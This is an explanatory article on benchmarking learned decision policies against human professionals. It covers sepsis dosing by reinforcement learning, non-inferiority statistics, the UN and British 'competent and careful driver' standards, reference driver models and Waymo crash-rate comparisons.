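# Human Professional Practice as a Safety Benchmark for Learned Decision Policies

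## What it means to test a decision policy against professionals

A practitioner benchmark tests an automated decision-maker by comparing its actions or results with those of qualified professionals on the same task. Regulators and researchers use these benchmarks where a wrong decision can injure or kill, in driving, directing aircraft, treating sepsis, dosing insulin and diagnosing patients. For general office and professional work, they more often use the term "human baseline", which means people's measured performance on the tasks used to score an AI system. In all these fields, the claim being tested is roughly that the machine does at least as well as people qualified to do the job. The strength of that claim depends on which people the machine is compared with and how the comparison is made.

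### One dosing decision

In one example, a patient in intensive care has sepsis, a condition in which an infection causes organs to fail. Every four hours, a clinician decides how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses this decision to explain reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions with good long-run results.

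The *state* is a summary of the patient at that moment, drawn from 47 recorded features such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The *action* is the pair of doses. The researchers sort each dose into five levels (none, plus four increasing ranges), which makes 25 possible actions at every step. A *decision policy* is a rule that maps the state to an action, and a learned policy gets its rule from data or from trial and error. A policy doesn't require a computer, so what the clinicians on a ward habitually do is also a policy, even if it is inconsistent. When researchers work from records of those clinicians' past decisions, it is called the behaviour policy.

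The *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result of an action. Gottesman and colleagues set it at zero for every step until the last, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward to expect, on average, from patients treated under it:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{H \sim \pi}[R], \qquad R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

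Here $H$ is a patient's history, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a policy under which 80 of every 100 patients live has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If 85 live, the value is 70. (Analysts often discount later rewards as well. At a factor of 0.95 per step, a reward thirteen steps away counts for about half.)

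A machine doses as well as clinicians if the value of its learned policy is at least as high as the value of the behaviour policy. Researchers may not simply try an unproven policy on thousands of patients, so much of the medical work relies on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's results from records made under an old one. The answer also depends on the chosen reward. If only survival counts, a patient who survives but loses both kidneys scores the same as one who leaves healthy. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a general dilemma in which an over-protective reward scheme leaves little of the benefit of using a learned policy, while a lax one can raise the risk considerably. Value is also an average, so quite different patients may die under two policies with the same value.

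### Why the comparator is a professional

Comparing a policy with professionals avoids the need to agree on an absolute safety target, such as a maximum number of deaths per thousand patients. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's report on self-driving vehicles, treats the required level of safety as a political question for ministers because it depends on which risks the public will accept. Society has already licensed professionals and tolerates the harm they do. The argument is that a machine that does no more harm than they do adds no risk beyond what people already tolerate.

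The European Union's 2013 regulation on railway risk, reproduced by Lexaris, sets out three principles for deciding whether the risk of a significant change is acceptable: codes of practice, comparison with similar parts of the railway, and explicit estimation of the risk. On a hospital ward, the equivalents would be to follow the guideline, match the clinicians, or meet a target rate.

Matching the clinicians has a weakness, however. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the human or automated systems used as baselines for AI often never went through formal certification. A developer who shows that a system is "no worse than baseline" therefore has a statistical argument about relative risk, but must still argue that the baseline was acceptable. A medical licence certifies that a person has met the requirements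 for practice, but it does not certify an error rate.

The public's tolerance of harm caused by people may also not extend to machines. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart observe that people accept risks that are familiar, voluntary or clearly beneficial to them more readily than risks that are new, strange or imposed. For a cyclist, the risk from a self-driving car is arguably new, strange and imposed. The public doesn't simply accept the deaths that bad drivers cause, either, and courts send such drivers to prison. The human rate of harm is therefore a weaker benchmark than it first appears, though it may be the best one available without an agreed target.

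### Four kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison measures agreement. The tester gives the policy states that professionals faced and counts how often its action matches theirs. A high count indicates safety only if the professionals chose well and the remaining disagreements are harmless. These are strong assumptions, since a policy that matches clinicians on 97 of 100 doses could still recommend fatal doses in the other three cases. Gottesman and colleagues also warn against combining agreement with outcomes by checking whether patients did best when the clinician's dose was close to the recommended one. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, so even a rule of never giving any drug can look good on that check.

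An examiner can instead mark technique, as with a learner driver or a trainee air traffic controller, by recording whether the candidate noticed hazards in time, kept a safe distance and followed the rules. Good marks indicate safety only if the marked behaviours are the ones that prevent harm, and if a candidate who shows them for an hour in an examination will keep showing them for years. Examiners of human candidates can rely on extensive knowledge of how people behave after they pass, but much less is known about how learned policies behave after an examination.

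Counting real-world outcomes comes closest to measuring what matters. The tester compares crashes per million miles, or deaths per thousand patients, under the policy and under professionals. A fair comparison requires equally difficult work (similar roads, equally sick patients), equally thorough records of harm, and enough events to tell the two rates apart. Another problem is that the data arrive only once the system is in use. The two Law Commissions accepted this, and expected a published safety standard for vehicles to be useful mainly after deployment.

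A simulator allows testing without putting anyone at risk. The policy and the professional, or a mathematical model of the professional, face the same simulated cases, and the program computes the outcome of each action. A good result applies to real practice only if the simulated patient or road responds as the real one would, including to actions that professionals never take and for which there is little data. The simulator must also be independent of the expertise being tested, which it may not be if its builders rely on the same expert model as the practice they want to test.

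These comparisons use process measures or outcome measures. A *process measure* scores how a person or policy made a decision, or whether the decision followed accepted technique, whatever the result. Agreement rates and examiners' marks are process measures. An *outcome measure* scores what happened afterwards, such as crashes, deaths or time in a safe glucose range, in the world or in a simulator. The two can disagree in any single case, since a patient may die despite getting the right dose or come to no harm from a reckless one. Such luck mostly evens out over many thousands of cases but not over a dozen, so in a small sample an examiner's marks may be more informative than the number of deaths.

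In sepsis, a death may come days after the doses that contributed to it, so testers look for an intermediate measure. Blood pressure is easy to read off the monitor, but Gottesman and colleagues caution that hitting a blood pressure target does not necessarily go with better survival. Safety engineers face a similar choice between lagging indicators, which count past accidents, and leading indicators, which are meant to give warning before one. Bragg and Habli want leading indicators for learned systems, but add that finding good ones depends on understanding the system's behaviour, which is itself difficult.

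Britain's current plan for self-driving vehicles relies on process before authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes to judge vehicles by behaviours such as vehicle control, hazard perception and obedience to traffic rules. It acknowledges that this approach assumes the roads will become safer overall if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do. That may well be right, but confirming it requires crash data.

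### Choosing the comparator

"As safe as a professional" does not specify which professional. In a hypothetical hospital, four in five clinicians are competent and attentive, and they make 10 serious dosing errors per 1,000 decisions. The rest are exhausted, distracted or out of their depth, and they make 60. If every clinician makes the same number of decisions, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 errors per 1,000. A learned policy that makes 15 would make fewer serious errors than the average clinician but more than a competent, attentive one.

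| Comparator | Serious errors per 1,000 decisions | Result for a policy that makes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average clinician | 20 | Passes |
| Written guideline, followed to the letter | 16 | Passes |
| Competent clinician | 10 | Fails |
| Best clinician | 4 | Fails |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the policy makes 25% fewer errors than clinicians make, even though it makes 50% more than a clinician who is doing the job properly.

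The average practitioner is a popular comparator partly because accident statistics already include everybody, but that also makes it a low bar. As the Law Commissions describe the term, the average driver is an average over everyone on the road, from the safe to the drowsy, the drunk and the disqualified. The competent practitioner is a more demanding comparator and has some standing in law. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the benchmark for judging whether a human driver is driving safely. But the department's call for evidence produced no clear definition of such a driver, and crash statistics do not separate drivers by competence. A tester who chooses this stricter comparator may well have no known error rate to test against.

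Matching the best practitioner makes sense as an aspiration, and Gottesman and colleagues hope for tools that help clinicians imitate the best doctors at their best moments. It is an awkward pass mark, though, because whoever has the best record out of a hundred clinicians probably owes some of it to luck, so the bar will be higher than anyone's true ability. A regulator who required this might also reject a policy that would have outperformed ninety-nine of the hundred.

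A written guideline avoids these difficulties because it is public, it is fixed, and a tester can check individual decisions against it. But it is written for the typical patient. Competent clinicians sometimes depart from it for good reasons, and a test of adherence would count those departures as errors.

The comparator also includes equipment and conditions. The Association of British Insurers and the vehicle research centre Thatcham told the Law Commissions that the fair comparison for a self-driving car is a person driving one of the safest modern cars, with advanced driver assistance. Others wanted to compare automated buses with ordinary buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) similarly criticises aggregate comparisons because a single overall figure can hide how human performance varies with experience,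 impairment and conditions.

### Non-inferiority and its margin

Even with the comparator settled, measured rates are uncertain, so "at least as good" needs a statistical meaning. Drug regulation offers *non-inferiority*, a statistical finding that a system is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes how to test for it when a higher outcome is better. Investigators compute a 95% confidence interval for the new treatment's result minus the comparator's, roughly the range of true differences that fits the data, and check that the whole interval lies above minus the margin. A treatment that is worse by the margin or more then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

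Suppose that 80% of patients survive under clinicians' dosing and 79% under a learned policy, and that the investigators set a margin of 3 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, the interval for the difference runs from about −4.5 to +2.5 points. Because it extends below −3, the trial has not shown non-inferiority. With 4,000 patients in each group and the same survival rates, the interval runs from about −2.8 to +0.8, so the trial shows non-inferiority, even though survival was slightly lower under the policy and the data remain compatible with more than two extra deaths per hundred patients.

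Whether that is tolerable is a clinical and moral judgement, not a statistical one. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the new draft is to replace, says that no rule can cover all clinical situations. The agency still insists on fixing the margin beforehand. In the example, investigators who widened it to 5 points after seeing the results could have passed the smaller trial too. The margin also has to suit how often the event occurs. One could argue for a margin of 3 points where 20% of patients die anyway. But if professionals make an error once in a thousand decisions, a policy could make it about thirty times as often and still pass with that margin.

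Poor trial conduct tends to blur real differences between groups. This makes success harder in a trial meant to show that one treatment is better, but easier in a non-inferiority trial, where the developer hopes to show that the groups are alike. If clinicians overrule a third of the policy's doses, for instance, their corrections may close much of the gap between the groups and make the policy look better than it is.

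A harder problem, at least for this subject, is that much professional practice has no randomised trials showing that it works. When a new drug proves non-inferior to an established one, that is good news because earlier randomised trials showed the established drug to be better than a placebo, and the agency expects applicants to provide that evidence. A policy that matches clinicians' dosing may be matching something that saves lives or something that makes little difference, and a non-inferiority test against those clinicians cannot show which.

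## Driving: the law's competent and careful human driver

In driving, the comparison with people has become a legal standard. Most drivers are licensed but aren't professionals, and lawmakers have chosen a good one, the "competent and careful" human driver, as the comparator. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the phrase with the adjectives reversed. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the same standard in what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The standard doesn't specify how early a car must brake, so regulators and researchers are still working out how to test for it.

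### What the UN rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations works under two treaties, so it adopted two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A companion Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement then starts its own process to bring such a text into national law, or gives notice that it cannot.

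The Department for Transport quotes the central sentence of the UN regulation, which requires the safety of an automated driving system to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The sentence opens with "As a general concept", which makes the human driver a point of comparison in a broader argument about safety rather than a test with a pass mark. The January 2026 draft also required the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The adopted rules keep this second requirement, and a system could meet one requirement but not the other.

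Much of the rest concerns how a manufacturer supports these claims. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling hazards) throughout the life of the driving system. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor and report on their performance, and every vehicle must carry a device that stores safety-relevant data.

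In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer therefore argues how its system compares with a human driver, and an approval authority has to judge the argument.

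Under the draft guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises it, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the human standard. They may compare the system with a model of a driver, assess its behaviour, or combine approaches, with no presumption that one is better. This flexibility makes sense for rules that have to cover both motorway systems and city taxis, but it lets two manufacturers meet the same requirement with quite different human drivers in mind. If a manufacturer could choose its comparator after testing, which drug investigators may not do with their margin, it would be tempted to pick one that its system beats, and the approval authority would have to notice.

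### When the rules take effect

Sources disagree about when the regulation would take effect. UN News and Connected Automated Driving expected it to enter into force about a month after its adoption. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026), and the Department for Transport expected early 2027.

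The United Nations (2026) sent formal notice of Regulation No. 185 to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted six months after that date unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. It should therefore enter into force around 30 January 2027, though not in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it yet. The "one month" may be a garbled reference to the notice, which followed the vote by about five weeks. The Global Technical Regulation has no single date of entry into force, because what happens after the forum's vote depends on national procedures.

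The guidance on the human standard is even later. In September 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles asked for the text to go to the forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). On this timetable, the regulation will take effect before the forum's members have agreed how to interpret its central phrase.

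### Britain's Act and the level of the standard

The British Act refers to the human driver less directly. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". In deciding whether it can, the Transport Secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. Ministers must frame those principles with the aim that the safety of authorised vehicles will be "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without those vehicles.

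The second aim adds to the first because total injuries could rise even if every driverless taxi matched a careful driver. This could happen if the taxis were cheap enough to draw large numbers of passengers off buses, which are much safer.

The Department for Transport published its draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, which is the lowest level the Act's wording allows. Behind this choice is a long disagreement. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had consulted on three candidates:

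- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. A heading in the Scottish Law Commission's joint report records the view that all three standards were too low. The second standard, read literally, is the most demanding because it requires a rate of zero at-fault accidents, which no finite amount of testing can demonstrate. The Commissions eventually left the choice to ministers, recommending that they publish a standard.

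The previous government then proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, which 56% of consultation respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some objected that the standard should be more ambitious, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet it at all. Many respondents asked what the phrase meant.

The complaint that the standard is too low came back in 2025, when the Department called for evidence. Respondents argued that careful and competent driving is unremarkable even for a person, and is little to require of a machine that never gets tired or drunk. They also thought a modest standard might weaken public support. A report by the consultancy DG Cities gives some evidence for this last point. It found that raising the standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support for the vehicles.

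The government replies that careful and competent drivers are already better than average ones. It also argues that a stricter British standard would depart from the UN rules, burden developers and delay any safety benefit the vehicles bring. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard in a way that a tester could measure, partly because respondents often associated the same behaviours with "higher" as with "careful and competent".

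The argument about delay has some force if the vehicles are safer than the people they replace, and the Department cites Waymo's American crash figures to support this. The argument about measurement is much weaker, because "careful and competent driver" has no clear definition either. If vagueness rules out the higher standard, it also counts against the chosen one. The main difference between the two is that other countries have agreed to use the lower standard.

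### Behaviours instead of crash rates

The draft turns the standard into ten principles. Several would be familiar to a learner driver: obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control of the vehicle, respond to hazards early, adapt to the road and the weather, and be predictable. Others cover vulnerable road users and emergency services. Under another, vehicles should improve safety for everybody without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. This matters because a fleet could reduce total injuries while hitting more cyclists. One principle applies only to machines, which should drive themselves only within their design limits.

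The tenth principle comes closest to defining the comparator. Under this principle, when a developer uses data from human drivers or comparisons with them, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. The data should also come from comparable places and circumstances, so a developer with excellent results from Arizona would need to explain why they apply in Leeds.

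Some people had suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent. The Department rejected this for the time being, mostly because of problems with the evidence. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful crash rates. If careful drivers crashed three times in every million miles, a fleet would need to drive about a million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, and a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have only a 5% chance of doing so. Human crash rates also vary by type of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and some police forces have had trouble with their data. The minister also needs evidence before the decision to authorise, and crash figures arrive after it.

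These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the condition of authorisation, but much weaker reasons for doing without one later. The Act requires the minister to report every year on how the authorised fleet performs, including against its two aims. But the draft sets no further target for safety outcomes, and crash statistics don't separate competent drivers from the rest, so the minister will probably be able to compare the fleet with drivers in general long before making a firm comparison with careful and competent ones.

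### Turning the phrase into a driving test

One way to test an automated system's driving is to use the institutions that already judge human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, is considering a definition of a careful and competent driver that does this for automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane without the driver's input. As the Department for Transport describes it, such a driver is proficient enough to qualify for the examiner training programme at the CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. Assessors then compare the system's driving with several categories drawn from human driving standards.

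The Dutch definition has the advantage of referring to real people, so researchers could record how such drivers handle a test route. These people drive much better than the ordinary licence holder, so the Dutch "careful and competent" driver may be better than the British one, even though both countries use the same words.

In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework into behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. Officials intend to use these first for applications to run commercial pilots and expect them to support full authorisation later.

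Good marks in any such examination may not predict how a learned policy will drive. A policy that handles forty roundabouts may still stop abruptly at the next one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, try to address this by pairing a licence-style examination with a statistical test in simulated traffic.

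*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Behavioral Competency Test, which examines individual driving skills, each in many versions of increasing difficulty. The test covers 14 skills, including following another car, turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian. For the cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, the researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from a public dataset. They defined each test case by the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds, and used these to calculate how hard the automated vehicle must brake to avoid a collision.

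They then graded the cases by how hard human drivers had braked in the recorded cut-ins. A case is medium risk if between 1% and 10% of drivers braked as hard as it requires, and high risk if fewer than 1% did. Cases that require harder braking than any recorded driver used count as infeasible, and the test leaves them out. Each remaining case runs three times, and a collision in any run is a failure.

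The researchers ran this test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that they acknowledge may not match commercial ones. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. It collided with pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of cases, and with oncoming vehicles that had strayed into its lane in 71%. It also failed the left turn across traffic, though it crashed in fewer than 3% of those cases.

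The passes also need careful interpretation. Autoware completed all 108 runs of the 36 cut-in cases without a collision. If the runs are treated as independent, that result is still consistent with a crash rate of nearly 3% in cases of similar difficulty. And because a pass only requires avoiding a collision, the system could pass while driving in a way no examiner would like. It overreacted to the other vehicle in 81% of the cut-ins, and in most of the crosswalk cases it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone.

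The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the system into simulated traffic around the University of Michigan's test site and estimates how often it crashes. Crashes are so rare that ordinary simulated driving would take far too long, so the simulator makes other vehicles behave dangerously more often than real ones do and then corrects for having done so. The correction is called importance sampling, and in its basic form the estimated crash rate is

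$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if test drive $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the drive's traffic situation $x_i$ on real roads, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. If a dangerous cut-in happens on one real drive in 10,000 and the simulator produces it on one drive in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

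Liu and colleagues used this method to estimate about 3 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, against 3 per million for the average human driver in Michigan. The simulated human traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure, which is some evidence that the simulator is realistic. It doesn't show that simulated drivers would respond realistically to a robot that stops for no apparent reason, because the real data contain few such robots. The competency test also checks for skills that a licensed driver ought to have, whereas this statistical test uses the average driver as its benchmark, which British ministers regard as too low a standard.

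### The reference driver in a cut-in

A driving test samples a candidate's behaviour over many situations, while a reference driver model predicts whether a competent human would have crashed in a particular one. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, contains such a model of a careful and competent driver.

The model divides the human response into three steps. First the driver perceives the danger, for example that a neighbouring car has begun to move into the driver's lane. Then there is a delay before the brakes come on. Finally the car brakes hard until it is going no faster than the vehicle ahead. If the model driver avoids the collision in a given scenario, the automated system should avoid it too.

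For a simple version of the model, let $\Delta v$ be the difference in speed between the two vehicles, $t_p$ the perception time, $t_d$ the delay and $a$ the braking deceleration. If the other vehicle holds its speed, the smallest gap at which the model driver avoids a crash is

$$g_{\min} = \Delta v\,(t_p + t_d) + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance the car closes before braking starts, and the second is the distance it closes while braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when another vehicle cuts in at 20 metres per second. Perception takes 0.5 seconds, the delay is 1 second, and the brakes immediately provide a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. These numbers are illustrative, not the regulation's parameters. The car closes 15 metres before it brakes and another 6.25 metres while braking, so the model driver needs a gap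 of 21.25 metres.

If the other vehicle cuts in 25 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it with almost 4 metres to spare. If it cuts in 20 metres ahead, the model driver hits it while still closing at about 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h). A regulator using this model would class a crash in the first case as avoidable and a crash in the second as unavoidable.

| Driver | Time before braking | Gap needed | Cut-in at 25 m | Cut-in at 20 m |
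|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who glances away for a second | 2.5 s | 31.25 m | Crashes | Crashes |
| Model driver | 1.5 s | 21.25 m | Avoids | Crashes |
| Model driver who had already slowed to 27 m/s | 1.5 s | 13.6 m | Avoids | Avoids |
| Automated system that reacts in half a second | 0.5 s | 11.25 m | Avoids | Avoids |

The top two rows show why attention matters so much to the choice of model driver. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compares its system with a model driver who always pays attention. The Department for Transport seems to be referring to this model when it mentions an operator that uses an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired. It says that such a driver may resemble the careful and competent one under some definitions. Real drivers sometimes look away, so a system that matches an attentive model driver in every scenario should do better than the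 average driver in those scenarios. How much better depends on how often people are distracted at the wrong moment, and that can't be worked out from the model driver.

In both models, someone still decides in advance how a good driver reacts. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, would prefer to learn the driver model from data. They object that existing benchmark models, including the one in Regulation No. 157, follow fixed rules and handle interactions among only one to three road users. They also cite studies that found such models inaccurate, including a 2025 validation paper by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman.

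Their proposed replacement is a "driver foundation model", a large model trained on vehicle movements filmed by drones. They report more than 7.5 million recorded trajectories. Given a traffic situation, the model would produce a path that a human might take and a range for quantities such as speed and braking, so a developer could see whether a vehicle's behaviour falls at, say, the 5th or 95th percentile of human behaviour. It would cover comfort, travel time and energy use as well as safety. The position paper presents a design and a dataset but no test of the finished model.

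The proposal would deal with busy junctions better than a three-step rule can, but it doesn't fit the legal standard well. Drones film everybody, and their footage can't show whether a driver is tired, drunk or looking at a phone. A model that learns from all traffic learns what people typically do, so the standard would again be the average driver. The developers could filter out the bad driving, as the British draft's tenth principle seems to require, but they would need a rule for recognising it, so somebody would still have to decide how a good driver behaves. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the model to control the other vehicles in simulated tests. If the same model supplied both the traffic and the standard, an error in it could go unnoticed, a problem that is even more serious in simulators for insulin dosing.

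### When the model driver crashes too

There is some merit in the argument that an automated system need not avoid a crash that the model driver could not have avoided. The legal standard is equivalence with a competent driver, and a system that crashes only where such a driver would also crash has not fallen below that standard in that scenario. We don't normally blame people for collisions that no reasonable driver could have prevented. Some crashes are unavoidable for any vehicle that relies on brakes and tyres, and failing systems for those would give a regulator no useful information.

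But the table shows the flaw in this inference. At 20 metres, the model driver crashes because it takes a second and a half to start braking. A system that reacts in half a second avoids the crash with almost 9 metres to spare, so the crash is unavoidable only for a human. If a manufacturer's system could react that quickly but hit the other vehicle anyway, for instance because of a software fault, the comparison with the model would excuse the fault.

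The model driver who had already slowed down poses a greater problem for the inference, because this driver has exactly the same reactions as the one who crashes. A careful person who sees a queue in the next lane may slow down, expecting somebody to pull out. A test that begins with the cut-in neither rewards this nor penalises a system that arrives at full speed. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish reacting to danger from staying out of it, and give the example of a vehicle that avoids lingering in another driver's blind spot. A system could match the model in every scenario and still crash more often than a careful driver because it gets into more of those scenarios.

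The line between avoidable and unavoidable crashes also depends on the data used to draw it. Liu and colleagues leave out cases beyond "observed human capabilities", a limit based on how hard people braked in the recorded cut-ins. But most drivers brake only as hard as they need to, so a dataset with few emergencies will understate human ability. An alert driver in a modern car may be able to avoid a crash in some of the cases classed as infeasible.

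Even when a collision is truly unavoidable, the system can reduce its severity. In the 20-metre case, a car that brakes like the model driver hits the other vehicle with a speed difference of 16 km/h, compared with 36 km/h for a car that doesn't brake. A score that records only whether there was a crash would be the same for both cars. Under the British draft's principle on safety for all, a vehicle should seek to minimise the potential for harm once a risk has arisen.

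The UN rules require freedom from unreasonable risk as well as equivalence with a human driver. A crash that the model driver couldn't have avoided may meet the equivalence requirement and still be unreasonable if a cheap software change would have prevented it. Regulators would do better to treat the model driver as a minimum standard, so that a system clearly fails if it crashes where the model driver wouldn't. Where both would crash, investigators still need to ask what the system could have done.

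## Driving: crash rates compared with human drivers

British officials decided against a crash-rate standard partly because trial fleets there have driven too few miles. Waymo's American fleet has driven enough for many comparisons. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers can therefore count crashes on real roads, without an examiner or simulator. They still have to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same journeys, which is much of the difficulty.

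### What the studies found

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into eleven types, such as crashes at intersections and crashes with cyclists. For each type, it compares Waymo's rate with a human rate built from police crash records and state mileage estimates. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2023), covers 7.1 million miles. Jang reports that it found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks.

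Waymo now applies the later study's methods to its growing mileage. The table gives the results to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with average human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
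| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These reductions are large, and chance does not plausibly explain them, but they vary by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for average drivers, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, which is only 48% fewer than the human figure and almost half of all their injury crashes.

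In most front-to-rear crashes involving an automated car, that car is probably the one in front. Jang examined crashes involving driverless cars from all American operators, mostly Waymo. In the more severe rear-end collisions, automated cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such collision has one vehicle in each position. Abrupt braking by automated cars might cause some of these collisions, though Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

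Waymo contributed to almost all of this evidence. It lists the Kusano papers among its own safety publications, supplies the mileage, and writes the crash reports, which NHTSA requires from every operator. However, the papers were peer reviewed, and Waymo publishes the data behind its figures so that others can repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, made their own comparison in 2026. According to Jang, they found that driverless Waymos were involved in police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

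Outside researchers still depend on what the operators write. Jang used a language model to classify the written crash descriptions and checked its answers against separate data on which parts of the vehicles had made contact. The model recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, which Jang attributes to the operators' framing. Operators have less room to frame an airbag deployment or a broken leg, so the outcomes in the table are more reliable than anything based on the descriptions.

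Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. In a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues counted the claims other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that there were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. These claim rates are 88% and 92% below those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's website still describes the study as under peer review.

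A liability claim alleges that somebody owes the victim money, so these figures track fault more closely than a count of every crash does. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which is close to the comparison British insurers had asked the Law Commissions for. The reductions in that comparison were 86% and 90%. The second figure is rough because it rests on only two bodily-injury claims. If average drivers would have produced 25, the true reduction could be from about 71% to 99%.

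### Building the human rate

A human crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, and both figures have to come from driving like Waymo's. Waymo's benchmark uses passenger-vehicle crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, and it excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

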